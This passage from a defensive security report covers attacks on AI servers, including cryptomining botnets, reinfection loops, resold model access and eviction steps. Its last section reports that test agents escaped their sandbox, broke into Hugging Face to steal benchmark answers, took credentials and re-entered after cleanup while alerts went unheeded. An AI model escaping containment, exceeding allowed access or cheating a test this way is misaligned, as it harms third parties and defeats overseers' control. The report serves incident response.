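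The case is better evidence about the attacker, who returned by the same route even after a public report. This may not have been the attacker's first return, since Clark's first report mentions sessions weeks apart.

### Malware that reinfects the same machine

On other servers, attackers have automated their return. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) describes a campaign against ComfyUI, a program for generating images with AI models. People often run it on rented machines with powerful graphics processors. Censys learned of the campaign on 12 March 2026, when it found the attacker's tools in a folder open to the internet.

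The attacker's scanner searched the address ranges of large cloud providers for ComfyUI servers that required no login. It then ran code through custom nodes, which are add-ons for ComfyUI. Some custom nodes run any Python code a user enters, and if a server had none of these, the scanner tried to install one. In one scan of about 6,400 addresses, the attacker's files listed 624 ComfyUI servers, 214 vulnerable ones and 97 successful attacks.

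Those are the attacker's own counts. When Censys checked servers from the list of vulnerable ones, many were open, but some required a login. The scanner may have been wrong about these, or their owners may have secured them since. The logs also show that the attacker encountered many decoys, so some of the 97 successes may have been decoys.

After a successful attack, the scanner cleared ComfyUI's job history and added two ways to reinfect the server. One was a fake add-on called "GPU Performance Monitor", which reported the name of the graphics processor but also downloaded the malware again every six hours. The other was a changed default workflow that ran the attack whenever ComfyUI started, so an owner who deleted the miner and restarted ComfyUI would have reinfected the server.

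The miner was also hard to delete. A separate process watched its folder and restored missing files, and the malware kept spare copies in up to four other places. If the malware had administrator rights, it installed code that hid its files and processes from the ordinary tools for listing them. The code changed the results those tools received, so it would not have stopped a kernel sensor from recording the miner's activity.

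### NadMesh's loop

NadMesh, a botnet that QiAnXin XLab began observing in early July 2026, can also reinfect a machine from outside. On each infected machine, it adds an SSH key, copies its program to three folders and creates hidden scheduled tasks that keep the program running. If the owner deletes the program but misses the tasks, it will soon return, and the attacker can still log in until the owner also removes the key.

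Meanwhile, the infected machines and the attacker's control server keep looking for vulnerable addresses:

- Each infected machine asks the control server for a range of addresses, scans it, attacks what it can and reports which services look vulnerable.
- Every 15 minutes, a script puts the addresses reported as vulnerable in the past 24 hours back in the queue, ahead of random ones.
- Another script does the same for the past seven days and gives those addresses the highest priority.
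- Every five minutes, a third script finds the 50 address blocks with the most vulnerable machines and adds 2,000 smaller scans within them.

NadMesh uses Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find AI servers running programs such as ComfyUI, Ollama, n8n and Langflow, and moves those servers up the queue.

If a server's owner removes the malware but doesn't fix the flaw, NadMesh would probably infect the server again. Each scan that finds the flaw creates a new record, which restarts the seven-day rescanning period. Once the owner fixes the flaw, NadMesh should stop rescanning the address after a week, though a random scan could still reach it.

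NadMesh's rule for avoiding decoys may also exclude some real servers. XLab interprets the rule as counting failed installations, but the published query counts ten installations not marked as failures. If the rule checks nothing else, NadMesh could list a real server as a suspected decoy after the owner repeatedly cleaned it and NadMesh repeatedly reinfected it.

XLab worked out the loop from NadMesh's code and says the botnet is still at an early stage. The code is good evidence of what the operator intended, but it doesn't show how many machines NadMesh has infected twice.

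| Campaign | What happens automatically | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| JADEPUFFER | A scheduled task contacts the attacker's server | 30 minutes |
| ShadowRay 2.0 | A scheduled task downloads and runs the attackers' latest script | 15 minutes |
| ComfyUI campaign | A fake add-on downloads the malware again | 6 hours |
| ComfyUI campaign, April version | The malware checks for a newer version of itself | 60 minutes |
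| NadMesh | The control server queues recently vulnerable addresses for another scan | 15 minutes |

Defenders can look for connections at regular intervals. A task that runs every 15 minutes makes 96 connections a day to the same place, which stands out on a gateway. The ComfyUI add-on's four downloads a day would be much harder to notice on a machine that often fetches models and packages.

### From one Ray cluster to the next

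Attackers can also use a compromised machine to find and attack new victims, as in ShadowRay 2.0, a campaign that Lumelsky and Elbaz reported in November 2025. Its attackers, who may have started in September 2024, exploited the same missing check in Ray that other attackers had exploited in 2023 and 2024.

Each compromised cluster searched for other exposed Ray dashboards and sent them a small test job. The job made each target contact an outside service, so the attackers could see that their code had run. They then sent the full malware, and the new cluster started scanning as well. This divided the scanning among many victims, so blocking one source would have stopped only a small part of it.

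The attackers also used compromised clusters for denial of service, which means overloading a system until it stops responding. Their tool targeted port 3333, which mining pools often use. Lumelsky and Elbaz suggest that the attackers were disrupting rival miners or renting out the capacity for attacks, but the port number alone isn't enough to tell which.

Some victims were large, including a cluster of more than a thousand machines that would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. A server in the campaign gave access to a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. Oligo learned much of this from the attackers' public code repositories and from the exposed dashboards, whose job histories showed the attackers' commands. Oligo says the campaign did not affect its own customers.

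Those repositories supplied the malware, so Oligo reported them. GitLab removed the first on 5 November, and by 10 November the attackers had a new one on GitHub. GitHub blocked that account on 17 November, and the attackers opened another within two hours. Taking down a repository stopped the scheduled downloads from it, but the attackers could still return using SSH keys they had added on some machines, or by submitting a new job to an exposed cluster, which would accept one from anyone.

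### Who should have closed the gap in Ray?

Ray's developers still regard the missing check as part of the design. According to their guidance, the owner has to provide security and isolation outside the cluster, for example with a firewall. On this view, putting Ray on the internet is the owner's deployment mistake. After the first campaign, the developers published advice on safe deployment, and their company, Anyscale, offers a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open.

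Lumelsky and Elbaz accept that the design is safe in a trusted network, but they object that many owners don't run Ray in one. In November 2025 they found more than 200,000 Ray servers on the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of their first investigation. Some of these were decoys, and Oligo confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or already compromised. Lumelsky and Elbaz also object that a disputed flaw gets no official fix, so an owner who installs every update may still be exposed without knowing it.

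Two campaigns in about two years suggest that written advice was not enough to keep clusters off the internet. Ray has since added token authentication, which would address much of Oligo's complaint as long as owners use it.

### Rival intruders on one machine

A server open to one attacker is usually open to others. On the Ray clusters, the attackers' scripts stopped known mining programs and any other process using more than 25% of a processor, except their own miner. The scripts also blocked access to rival mining pools and changed firewall rules so that other intruders couldn't get back in. The intruder in Microsoft's LiteLLM case also deleted other miners' scheduled tasks.

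Censys found that the ComfyUI malware also includes code to take over Hisana, which appears to be a rival mining botnet. If Hisana is on the machine, the malware changes Hisana's settings to send the proceeds to the new attacker. It then occupies a network port that Hisana needs, so that Hisana can't restart under its old operator. Censys doesn't report how often the malware found Hisana, but the attacker had probably encountered it before writing this code.

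These fights can interrupt the owner's work. A training job can easily use more than 25% of a processor, and Lumelsky and Elbaz say that the attackers often stopped legitimate programs. The ComfyUI malware lists more than 100 processes to stop, including several that seem to belong to Jupyter notebooks. A version from April 2026 also reserves each Nvidia graphics processor for a single program, so the owner's model may fail to start on one that the miner has already claimed. Unexplained crashes and failed starts are worth investigating as a possible intrusion, even on a cluster where high load is normal.

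Rivals also destroy evidence. If a user's list of scheduled tasks contains an entry that looks like mining, the April version deletes the whole list, which could remove the owner's scheduled backups along with traces of an earlier intruder. An investigator who finds only the latest miner may then date the break-in too late and overlook credentials that the earlier intruder copied. A rival's firewall rules can also mislead the owner, because a scan from outside might find the server closed and report it as safe while the flaw remains and the intruder is still inside.

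### Selling computing power and model access

Besides mining cryptocurrency on a compromised machine, an intruder can sell other people the use of it. The ComfyUI attacker had a script that installed a proxy on a victim's machine. A proxy relays other people's traffic so that it appears to come from the victim. The attacker's control panel kept a separate list of these proxies and could export all their connection details at once. Censys takes this as a sign that the attacker meant to sell access, but it reports no customers or sales.

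The best evidence of a market comes from Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*. They work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, and they describe a supply chain with three stages:

1. A network of scanners finds model servers and MCP tool servers that are open to the internet.
2. Systems connected to a website called silver.inc test the servers, for example by trying placeholder keys, listing the models and judging the quality of the answers.
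3. The website sells access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price. It advertises on Discord and Telegram and takes cryptocurrency and PayPal.

Suppose a customer pays a seller $50 for model use that normally costs $100. If the seller is using a stolen key, the key's owner pays the full $100 and the seller keeps nearly all of the $50. If the model runs on a victim's own server, the victim pays for the electricity or cloud rental, and legitimate users may wait longer for answers. The signs in the victim's records are the same as for other LLMjacking.

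Pillar's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. Not all of them can be attributed to silver.inc, because by late January 60% of the attack traffic came from what Cohen and Fogel consider a separate campaign against MCP servers.

The connection between the scanners and the seller is also partly inferred. Tests by silver.inc followed public scanning by two to eight hours on average. Cohen and Fogel say the seller might run its own scanners or just read the results of public ones. The case for resale is still strong, because the same operation tested exposed servers and advertised cheap access to models. A purchased request arriving at a decoy would be the most direct proof, since it would link a sale to a particular server.

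### Mycelium, an advertised design

*Mycelium Framework* (Morag, 2026) describes a more ambitious plan to sell AI computing from infected machines. Morag found the plan advertised on an underground forum. Morag's employer, Flare, sells monitoring of such forums.

The advertised software would sort infected machines by their resources, such as graphics processors, local models, stolen provider keys and logged-in browser sessions, and assign each machine suitable work. A machine with a stolen key for an expensive commercial model might write convincing messages to company executives. One running Ollama might produce spam in bulk, and one with only an ordinary processor might prepare data or scan for targets. If a machine failed, the software would give its task to another.

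The seller provided no source code and no proof that the software runs. Morag found no other trace of it in underground sources and thinks much of the advertisement looks exaggerated. Morag still considers the design feasible because earlier malware already used most of its parts. That is a reason to take the idea seriously, but it doesn't show that the parts would work together. Owners may switch off infected machines or cancel stolen keys at any time, so the software would have to keep moving work between unreliable machines.

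Some attackers already keep the kind of inventory that Mycelium would need. The ComfyUI control panel records each victim's memory and graphics processors, and NadMesh reports which models and MCP tools it finds. For now, the advertisement is the only evidence of a botnet that automatically divides AI work among its victims.

### Stolen credentials that work elsewhere

The JADEPUFFER agent had an administrator's password for the MySQL database, but Sysdig never saw the agent steal it. Clark wrote in the first report that the origin of the credentials was unknown. Days later, in an interview that Syzov relays, Clark said that someone had obtained them in an earlier compromise and supplied them to the operation.

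This is the clearest case of credentials from one intrusion being used in another. The consequences were severe. The attacker hardly needed the Langflow server, since the password would have worked from any machine that could reach the database. But Clark did not say which system the password came from, when it was stolen or how Sysdig found out. The earlier compromise may not have involved AI infrastructure.

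Other campaigns show how easily attackers could get such credentials from machine learning systems. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the attackers on one Ray cluster found a login in a job's settings that gave full control of a production application's database. The ComfyUI malware used SSH keys from infected machines to log in to others. On its second visit, the JADEPUFFER agent tried credentials from the Langflow server on internal databases, though Clark doesn't say whether any worked.

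Reuse of this kind is hard to trace because the evidence is split between two systems. The first machine may have recorded a program reading a password file, but not what the thief did with the password. The second system records a login with the correct password. If different companies own the two systems, each might see only its own record.

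## Which monitoring gaps leave a compromised machine open to reuse, and what closes them?

The malicious LiteLLM package of March 2026 followed a second break-in at Aqua Security, which already knew about the first. Aqua maintains Trivy, the scanner through which attackers got LiteLLM's publishing token. In late February an attacker stole an access token from Trivy's build system. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials. Trend Micro quotes Aqua's analysis as saying that the replacement "wasn't atomic", meaning that the credentials were not all changed at once, "and attackers may have been privy to refreshed tokens". On 19 March a group called TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious version of Trivy. Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack via Trivy and LiteLLM* dates the attack on LiteLLM to five days later.

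Aqua had 18 days' warning, so the weakness was in the response after detection. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool* distinguishes eradication, which removes malware and other technical traces, from eviction, a coordinated effort to remove the intruder and prevent a return. Owners of AI systems can easily remove the malware and other traces without evicting the intruder.

### What a patch or a deleted miner leaves behind

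Patching a flaw doesn't remove a login key that an intruder has already added. In Microsoft's LiteLLM case, the intruder had added such a key, so updating LiteLLM alone would have left a way in, even though a vulnerability scanner would have reported the gateway as fixed. Outside AI, Kocho's *Cybersecurity Roundup* (2026) warns that attackers who stole cryptographic keys from Microsoft SharePoint servers may keep their access after the owners patch the original flaw.

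If strangers could reach a server while the flaw was open, the remedy is to search it for signs of intrusion before marking it as fixed. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) says to look for persistence on other likely targets as well as the machines known to be affected. Otherwise, it warns, the incident may continue indefinitely on machines that nobody is checking.

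Deleting a miner can be equally misleading, because the processor load falls and the alert clears even if a login key, which uses no processor time, is left behind. The owner therefore has to check login keys, scheduled tasks, start-up files and system services. Underhill (2025) reports in *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* that the ShadowRay 2.0 attackers also used system services. It is also worth confirming that deleted files are gone, because a clean-up script that ignores errors could fail on the LiteLLM intruder's unchangeable directories and still report success.

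Restarting a container may remove less than the owner expects. A program in a container can use files from three places: the image from which the container started, changes made inside the container, and volumes, which are storage areas that outlast it. Restarting the same container normally keeps all three. Replacing it discards the changes made inside, but an altered image or volume will bring the intruder's code back. For example, the RAGFlow hook would have survived a replacement if the application's files had been on a volume.

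An owner can detect an altered image by comparing its digest, a fingerprint calculated from its contents, with the digest the team recorded elsewhere when it built the image. Checking the image's name is not enough, because an intruder who can write to the registry can give the same name to a different image. Volumes need a separate check because they change during normal use.

Stored models need a similar check. A signature made before the break-in can show that a model has not changed since, provided the intruder couldn't use the signing key. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published a framework for signing model files in November 2025, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025).

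### Keys replaced in only one place

After an intrusion, an owner may put a new provider key in the gateway's settings but forget to cancel the old one in the provider's account. The thief can then keep using the old key from any machine. Other credentials can cause similar problems.

| Credential | What an incomplete replacement leaves | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider key | The old key still works at the provider | Cancel it in the provider's account |
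| Virtual key issued by the gateway | The thief can still send requests, which the new provider key pays for | Cancel and reissue the gateway's virtual keys |
| Temporary cloud credentials | Copies work until they expire | Block sessions issued before the clean-up |
| Database login | The thief can connect directly, without the gateway | Change the password in the database and restrict who can connect |
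| Kubernetes account token | The thief can still give orders to the cluster | Replace the token and check what the account created |
| Package publishing token | The thief can release malicious versions | Cancel it and check every release since the theft |

The list should include every credential the machine could reach, even if there is no record that the intruder took it, because reading a key from memory may leave no trace.

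The order in which the owner replaces credentials also matters. Suppose a gateway uses its cloud role to fetch provider keys from a secret store. If the owner replaces the provider key while the thief still has credentials for that role, the thief can fetch the new key. The owner should first cut off any credential that can read or create others. Aqua's gradual replacement of credentials created this risk.

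Stolen keys may remain a threat for months. NopalCyber (2026), a security company, reports that on 2 July the FBI warned about credentials stolen through Trivy and LiteLLM, which it expected criminals to use well after the original intrusion. A month without detected misuse is therefore a poor reason to keep a stolen key active.

Preparation makes stolen keys easier to replace. Microsoft recommends giving each team its own virtual key with a spending limit, and keeping provider keys in a managed secret store instead of the gateway's environment. Cancelling one team's key then interrupts only that team's applications, and the limit caps the bill if nobody notices the theft. But a secret store doesn't protect keys from an intruder who controls a gateway that is allowed to read them.

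### Alerts closed too early

An analyst who removes a miner will often close the alert and treat the machine as normal again. This is risky because one group's break-in may give another group a way in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Attackers got in through an earlier compromise in 10% of all intrusions and in 30% of ransomware attacks, where the share had been 15% in 2024.

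The median time between one group's entry and its hand-off of access to a second group fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, mainly because the first group now often installs the second group's malware itself. The damage can take longer to follow. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a case in which about 70 minutes passed before the second group began working on the system. For this reason, Kutscher advises defenders to treat minor malware alerts as urgent.

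Mandiant's clients are a selected group, and none of these figures is specific to AI systems. The figures also measure how often one compromise leads to another, not the share of cleaned machines that attackers break into again. There seems to be no reliable figure for that share among AI servers.

Even without one, an owner has good reason to monitor a recently compromised machine more closely. In the earlier example of package installations, only about one alert in 5,000 was real. Now suppose that on a machine someone broke into last week, one installation in 1,000 is malicious. With the same detection and false alarm rates (99% and 1%), the formula gives:

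(0.99 × 0.001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 9%

On a machine that has been broken into before, about one alert in 11 would be real, so a rule that is useless across a whole cluster could be worth running there. The team needs a list of these machines that records the date of each break-in, how the intruder got in, and the addresses, file names and login keys the intruder used. Each entry should be tied to the service rather than the container, or it will be lost when Kubernetes replaces the container.

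Reports from outsiders belong on the same list. NIST's examples include a complaint that one of the organisation's machines is attacking somebody else. Such a complaint may be the first sign that an intruder is reusing the machine. In 2025, organisations detected the first evidence themselves in only 52% of Mandiant's cases.

### Logs that expire before anyone needs them

To evict an intruder, an owner has to know when the access began. The median dwell time Mandiant reported rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. It was 122 days for both espionage and cases of North Korean IT workers, who get jobs under false identities. These figures don't separate out AI systems either.

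An organisation that keeps 90 days of logs would have lost the record of the first entry in at least half of the 122-day cases. Kutscher also describes a backdoor, BRICKSTORM, that remained on network equipment for nearly 400 days. Haq's summary, on the legal site JD Supra, of joint guidance from several countries' security agencies says that identifying an incident can take up to 18 months.

*Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), a memo from the White House budget office, now requires US federal agencies to keep logs immediately searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least a year. The logs must show how an attacker first got in and moved between systems. A year of logs would only partly cover BRICKSTORM, and for an 18-month intrusion, the logs from the first six months would be gone.

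The memo is also inconsistent. Its minimum requirements include six months of searchable logs, but its scale for measuring progress requires only three months at "Advanced", the highest level with a deadline. An agency could therefore meet the deadline while falling short of the minimum.

Vought's memo replaced a 2021 rule that had required agencies to keep more data than most could afford or use. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that 20 of 23 agencies missed that rule's August 2023 deadline. A private owner with a limited budget can keep different records for different periods. For an AI gateway, the records most worth keeping for a year are program starts, logins, configuration changes and the virtual key behind each request. Full prompts and file-open records take much more space, and prompts may contain private data, so a shorter period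 may be enough for them. The machine has to send all of these logs elsewhere as it produces them. Once an investigation begins, somebody also has to suspend automatic deletion, or evidence will keep expiring while the team works.

### An order of eviction

Organisations have struggled with "the correct sequencing of actions" for removing advanced intruders, CISA's Jermaine Roebuck said in remarks that MeriTalk reported. NIST's guidance covers most of the necessary actions without putting them in one fixed order. For a compromised AI server, the following order makes sense:

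1. Isolate the machine from the network, but leave it running. This stops the intruder from sending out more data or attacking others, and keeps the evidence in memory. Cancel any stolen keys that are costing money or giving access to other systems.
2. Preserve memory, logs and a copy of the disk. Rebuilding destroys all of these, and some miners exist only in memory.
3. Find the entry and its date. The date shows which images and backups are old enough to trust, and the method shows which other machines to check.
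4. Rebuild from a known-good image. The team then doesn't have to find every change the intruder made.
5. Replace every credential the machine could reach. New keys should go only onto the rebuilt machine, because the old one may still contain something like the RAGFlow hook, which would steal them.
6. Close the entry, by installing the fix, adding a login or removing the service from the internet. The known-good image may contain the original flaw.
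7. Reconnect the machine, starting with the few connections it needs. Any unexpected connection is easier to see while there is little traffic.
8. Watch for the old signs, such as the same addresses, login keys and scheduled tasks, and for attempts to use the cancelled credentials. These can show that the intruder is trying to return.

The team may have to repeat some steps. For example, if the investigation finds a second compromised machine, step 5 applies to its credentials too.

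There is some disagreement about whether to copy the evidence or contain the machine first. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) recommends making forensic copies before containment, and saving the model's weights and the state of any vector database, which stores documents for searching by meaning. Copying terabytes may take hours, during which an intruder who is still connected could steal more. Disconnecting the machine from the network first is usually better, though some malware might detect the disconnection and erase itself. NIST suggests that software could automatically halt an infected container. This is fast but can discard the container's memory, so pausing the container would be better where the platform allows it.

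A team may also want to leave the intruder connected and watch. NIST accepts that this can produce evidence, but it advises consulting lawyers first and warns that the intruder may reach other systems in the meantime. Because of that risk, the case for waiting is weak on a gateway that holds many working keys.

Somebody also needs authority to take the model offline. In the Coalition's sample plan, an engineer does it, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, and the legal team gives advice. If the engineer has to wait for that advice in the middle of the night, the intruder gains time, so it is better to agree in advance when the engineer can act alone.

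### Where official guidance stops

NIST's 2025 guidance applies to AI servers as it does to any others, but it doesn't mention AI gateways or model stores. Responders therefore won't learn from it that virtual keys can outlast the provider key behind them, or how to decide whether a stored model is safe to restore. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, a set of NIST slides from May, Nelson (2026) was still asking which incidents would justify new guidance.

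CISA's eviction tool also has no countermeasures specific to AI gateways, model registries or model files. A defender enters what the intruder did, as text or as MITRE ATT&CK technique numbers, and the tool returns suitable countermeasures. A November 2025 copy of the list contains 152, including rebuilding a compromised machine, replacing SSH and API keys, replacing Kubernetes tokens and removing scheduled tasks. The list covers most of what the LiteLLM case required, but the owner has to work out which keys and files the general instructions apply to.

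NIST is preparing a separate profile on cybersecurity and AI. According to KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI*, the draft proposes that response plans include disabling a model's ability to act on its own, analysing its logs and restoring validated versions. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, describes the version discussed in January 2026 as a preliminary draft.

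For now, the Coalition's framework is more specific. It recommends returning to a secure model version and restoring service in phases under closer monitoring. According to kkmookhey in *Incident Response*, it also includes a sample plan for abuse of infrastructure credentials. But the framework is industry advice, and much of it concerns prompts and model behaviour, which matter less when the intruder has a login key.

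### Reconnecting before the flaw is closed

In an invented example, an insurer finds a cryptocurrency miner on its LiteLLM gateway on a Friday. By 6 p.m. the team has rebuilt the gateway and replaced every key, and it reconnects the gateway to the internet so that claims staff can work over the weekend. The rebuilt gateway still runs the old version of LiteLLM, and the update isn't due until 9 a.m. on Monday.

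Suppose successful attacks reach such a server at a constant average rate of r per day. In a very short interval of length h, the chance of avoiding one is about 1 − rh. Multiplying the chances for all the intervals in t days gives exp(−rt), so the chance of at least one new compromise is:

1 − exp(−rt)

If r is 0.5, or one successful attack every two days on average, the chance of at least one successful attack is 39% in one day and 97% in seven. The insurer's gateway is exposed for 63 hours, or 2.625 days, so the chance is 73%. The intruder would also get the new keys, and the team would have to replace them all again. If the team had kept the gateway off the internet until Monday, r would have been close to zero.

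The formula covers only new attacks through the open flaw. If the team had missed a login key, the first intruder could still return after the update.

A constant rate also understates the risk to a server already on an attacker's list. Suppose 10% of exposed servers are on such lists and face 4.1 successful attacks a day, while the other 90% face 0.1. The average is still 0.5, but the chance of a compromise within a day is 98% for a listed server and 10% for an unlisted one. The insurer's gateway is probably listed, since somebody has already broken into it. NadMesh puts recently vulnerable addresses ahead of random ones in its queue.

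The rate also changes over time. Expert Insights' *Attackers Exploit Enterprise AI Infrastructure To Launch Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that Zenity Labs' decoys received hundreds of attempts to exploit a LiteLLM flaw on the day the developers fixed it. When the rate varies, the expected number of successful attacks over the whole period replaces rt. For example, if two successful attacks are expected on the first day and 0.5 on each of the next two, the total is three and the chance of compromise is 95%. Attempts counted on decoys are a poor estimate of r, because many fail. The formula is more useful for comparing delays than for predicting when a particular server will be compromised.

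Owners with many vulnerable servers have to choose which to fix first. In a 2026 directive, CISA tells federal agencies to consider whether the system is exposed, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them, according to Digital Watch's *CISA updates vulnerability remediation rules*. An unpatched LiteLLM gateway on the internet would rank high on all four criteria. Digital Watch does not list a previous compromise among them, but the calculation above suggests that it should raise a server's priority.

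### Rebuilding or cleaning in place

Rebuilding a gateway may take an hour, but rebuilding a compromised machine is harder to justify when it is one of many in a long training run or has graphics processors the owner might not be able to replace.

Suppose a run uses 64 machines with eight processors each, at $3 per processor-hour, or $1,536 an hour in total. The run saves a checkpoint, a copy of its progress, every four hours, and rebuilding one machine takes two hours. Rebuilding then loses at most six hours of work on the whole cluster, worth about $9,200. If a second incident would cost $200,000, cleaning the machine in place is cheaper only if the chance that it leads to one is below about 4.6%. An owner who can't say how the intruder got in has little basis for believing the chance is that low. Cleaning looks better if a second incident would cost little, or if the owner has complete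 records of what the intruder changed.

Discarding checkpoints saved after the break-in may cause a larger loss. If the intruder had been there for 14 days, Mandiant's median, discarding all the work since then would cost about $516,000. Good logs could reduce that loss by showing that the intruder arrived later or never touched the checkpoints. Fingerprints recorded on another system can show whether a checkpoint has changed since the run saved it, but not whether the training was sound, because an intruder could have altered the data or the software beforehand. After an ordinary mining attack, the owner can reasonably keep a checkpoint that passes these checks, preferably in a format that can't run code. The owner has more reason to go back to an earlier checkpoint if the intrusion was aimed at the model.

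A middle course is to block the machine's internet access and remote logins until the next checkpoint, then rebuild it. Many training jobs can run for a few hours without the internet. But the machine still has to exchange data with the other machines in the job, so this works only if the intruder hasn't reached any of them. In ShadowRay 2.0, the attackers could run jobs on every machine in a cluster, so rebuilding one would have achieved little.

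If processors are scarce, the owner can reinstall the same machine from a new disk image instead of returning it to the cloud provider and hoping for another. This normally removes a cryptocurrency miner. NIST recommends considering new hardware only when the intruder is highly sophisticated and the full extent of their methods is unknown. For intrusions between these two cases, the owner can also update the firmware, the built-in software that a new disk image doesn't replace.

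A rebuild also requires a clean copy. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now attack backup systems and delete backups from cloud storage, and recommends backups that nobody can alter, kept separate from the company's main login system. For AI systems, these backups should include the container images, the model weights and the workflow definitions. Underhill suggests routinely reinstalling cluster machines automatically. This limits how long an intruder's changes can last and tests the clean image before an emergency.

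## Can detection keep up when the intruder is an AI agent?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Monitoring at both companies picked up the agents' activity, so detection kept up in a narrow sense, but the response was slower. At Hugging Face, the alarm did not reach the on-call staff in time, and OpenAI staff looked into an early alert and let the test continue.

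### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do without them. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to an internal research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their exercises and set out to steal them. Some exercises may have no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

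The agents found 14 working Hugging Face user keys in a public dataset. They then uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's processing software return secrets from the machine it ran on, and later run commands.

| Time (UTC, July 2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July, 02:28 | Earliest action that Hugging Face recovered, outside its own systems |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face machine returns its secrets to the agents |
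| 11 July, 16:07 | The agents run their first command on a Hugging Face machine |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cut network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
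| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The first alarm at Hugging Face is harder to date. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July, the day it cut the agents off.

Accounts of how long the intrusion lasted differ mainly because they measure different things. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about four and a half days, but the agents spent the first two outside Hugging Face's internal systems. Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives five days. Hugging Face's first disclosure describes movement through its clusters "over a weekend". The intrusion took about 58 hours from the first stolen secrets to the last recovered action.

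The companies also disagree about when the agents took over an outside machine they used as a base. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the consultancy noze, puts the first commands there at 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI puts them at 08:30. OpenAI also found that agents in an unrelated test had used leaked Hugging Face user keys in May, but it has no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion.

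### What the agents reached

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and gained administrator rights on at least one underlying machine. They took credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, databases, code repositories and internal messaging, along with dozens of keys for outside services. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

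The effect on customers was much smaller. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to the exercises, and the only customer records they read were technical data about searches. The agents also read an internal database, but noze reports that network flow records ruled out bulk copying.

The accounts differ on how much the agents controlled. OpenAI describes administrator-level access to one cluster and a privileged container in another. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) says that one stolen credential, which several clusters shared, gave the agents administrator rights across Hugging Face's entire internal infrastructure. The difference may be that ZenML is describing the access the credential allowed, while OpenAI is describing what the agents did with it.

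The accounts also differ on source code. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches. OpenAI says its agents modified a private repository and opened a draft change, which started an automated build, before the change was closed and its branch deleted. In both accounts, no malicious code reached a release.

Other companies besides Hugging Face were involved. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the agents got into four accounts on four services. One victim, a customer of the cloud company Modal, had left an application open to the internet. The agents used that application as their outside base but did not breach Modal's own platform. Anthropic has also disclosed that its models breached three organisations.

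### The alarms at each company

At Hugging Face, several monitoring tools recorded suspicious activity. The company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and says it flagged the compromise by correlating several signals. But according to ZenML, the system rated the activity as less serious than it was and did not page the on-call staff. A less favourable account in noze says the signals were never connected while the attack was running. The agents were busiest on a Saturday, when fewer people are likely to be looking at alerts that don't page anyone.

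OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported a scan of network ports inside the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A port scan is easy to dismiss as normal when it comes from a test of hacking ability, just as a package installation is on a notebook server.

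On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights on an internal server that supplied software packages. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server, but let the same agents keep working alongside it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the incident did not know how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and just after midnight the agents were back on the internet.

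The alert on 19 July was about unusual requests from the package server's cloud identities. That day, agents based on a different model had found a signing key and related code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the server's storage. They used these to create new administrator credentials. A search for login keys and scheduled tasks would not have found this way back in, because the agents could make a new credential whenever they needed one.

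OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the intrusion to OpenAI's agents only after comparing evidence. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion, and that its investigation had found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

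### How fast is an agent?

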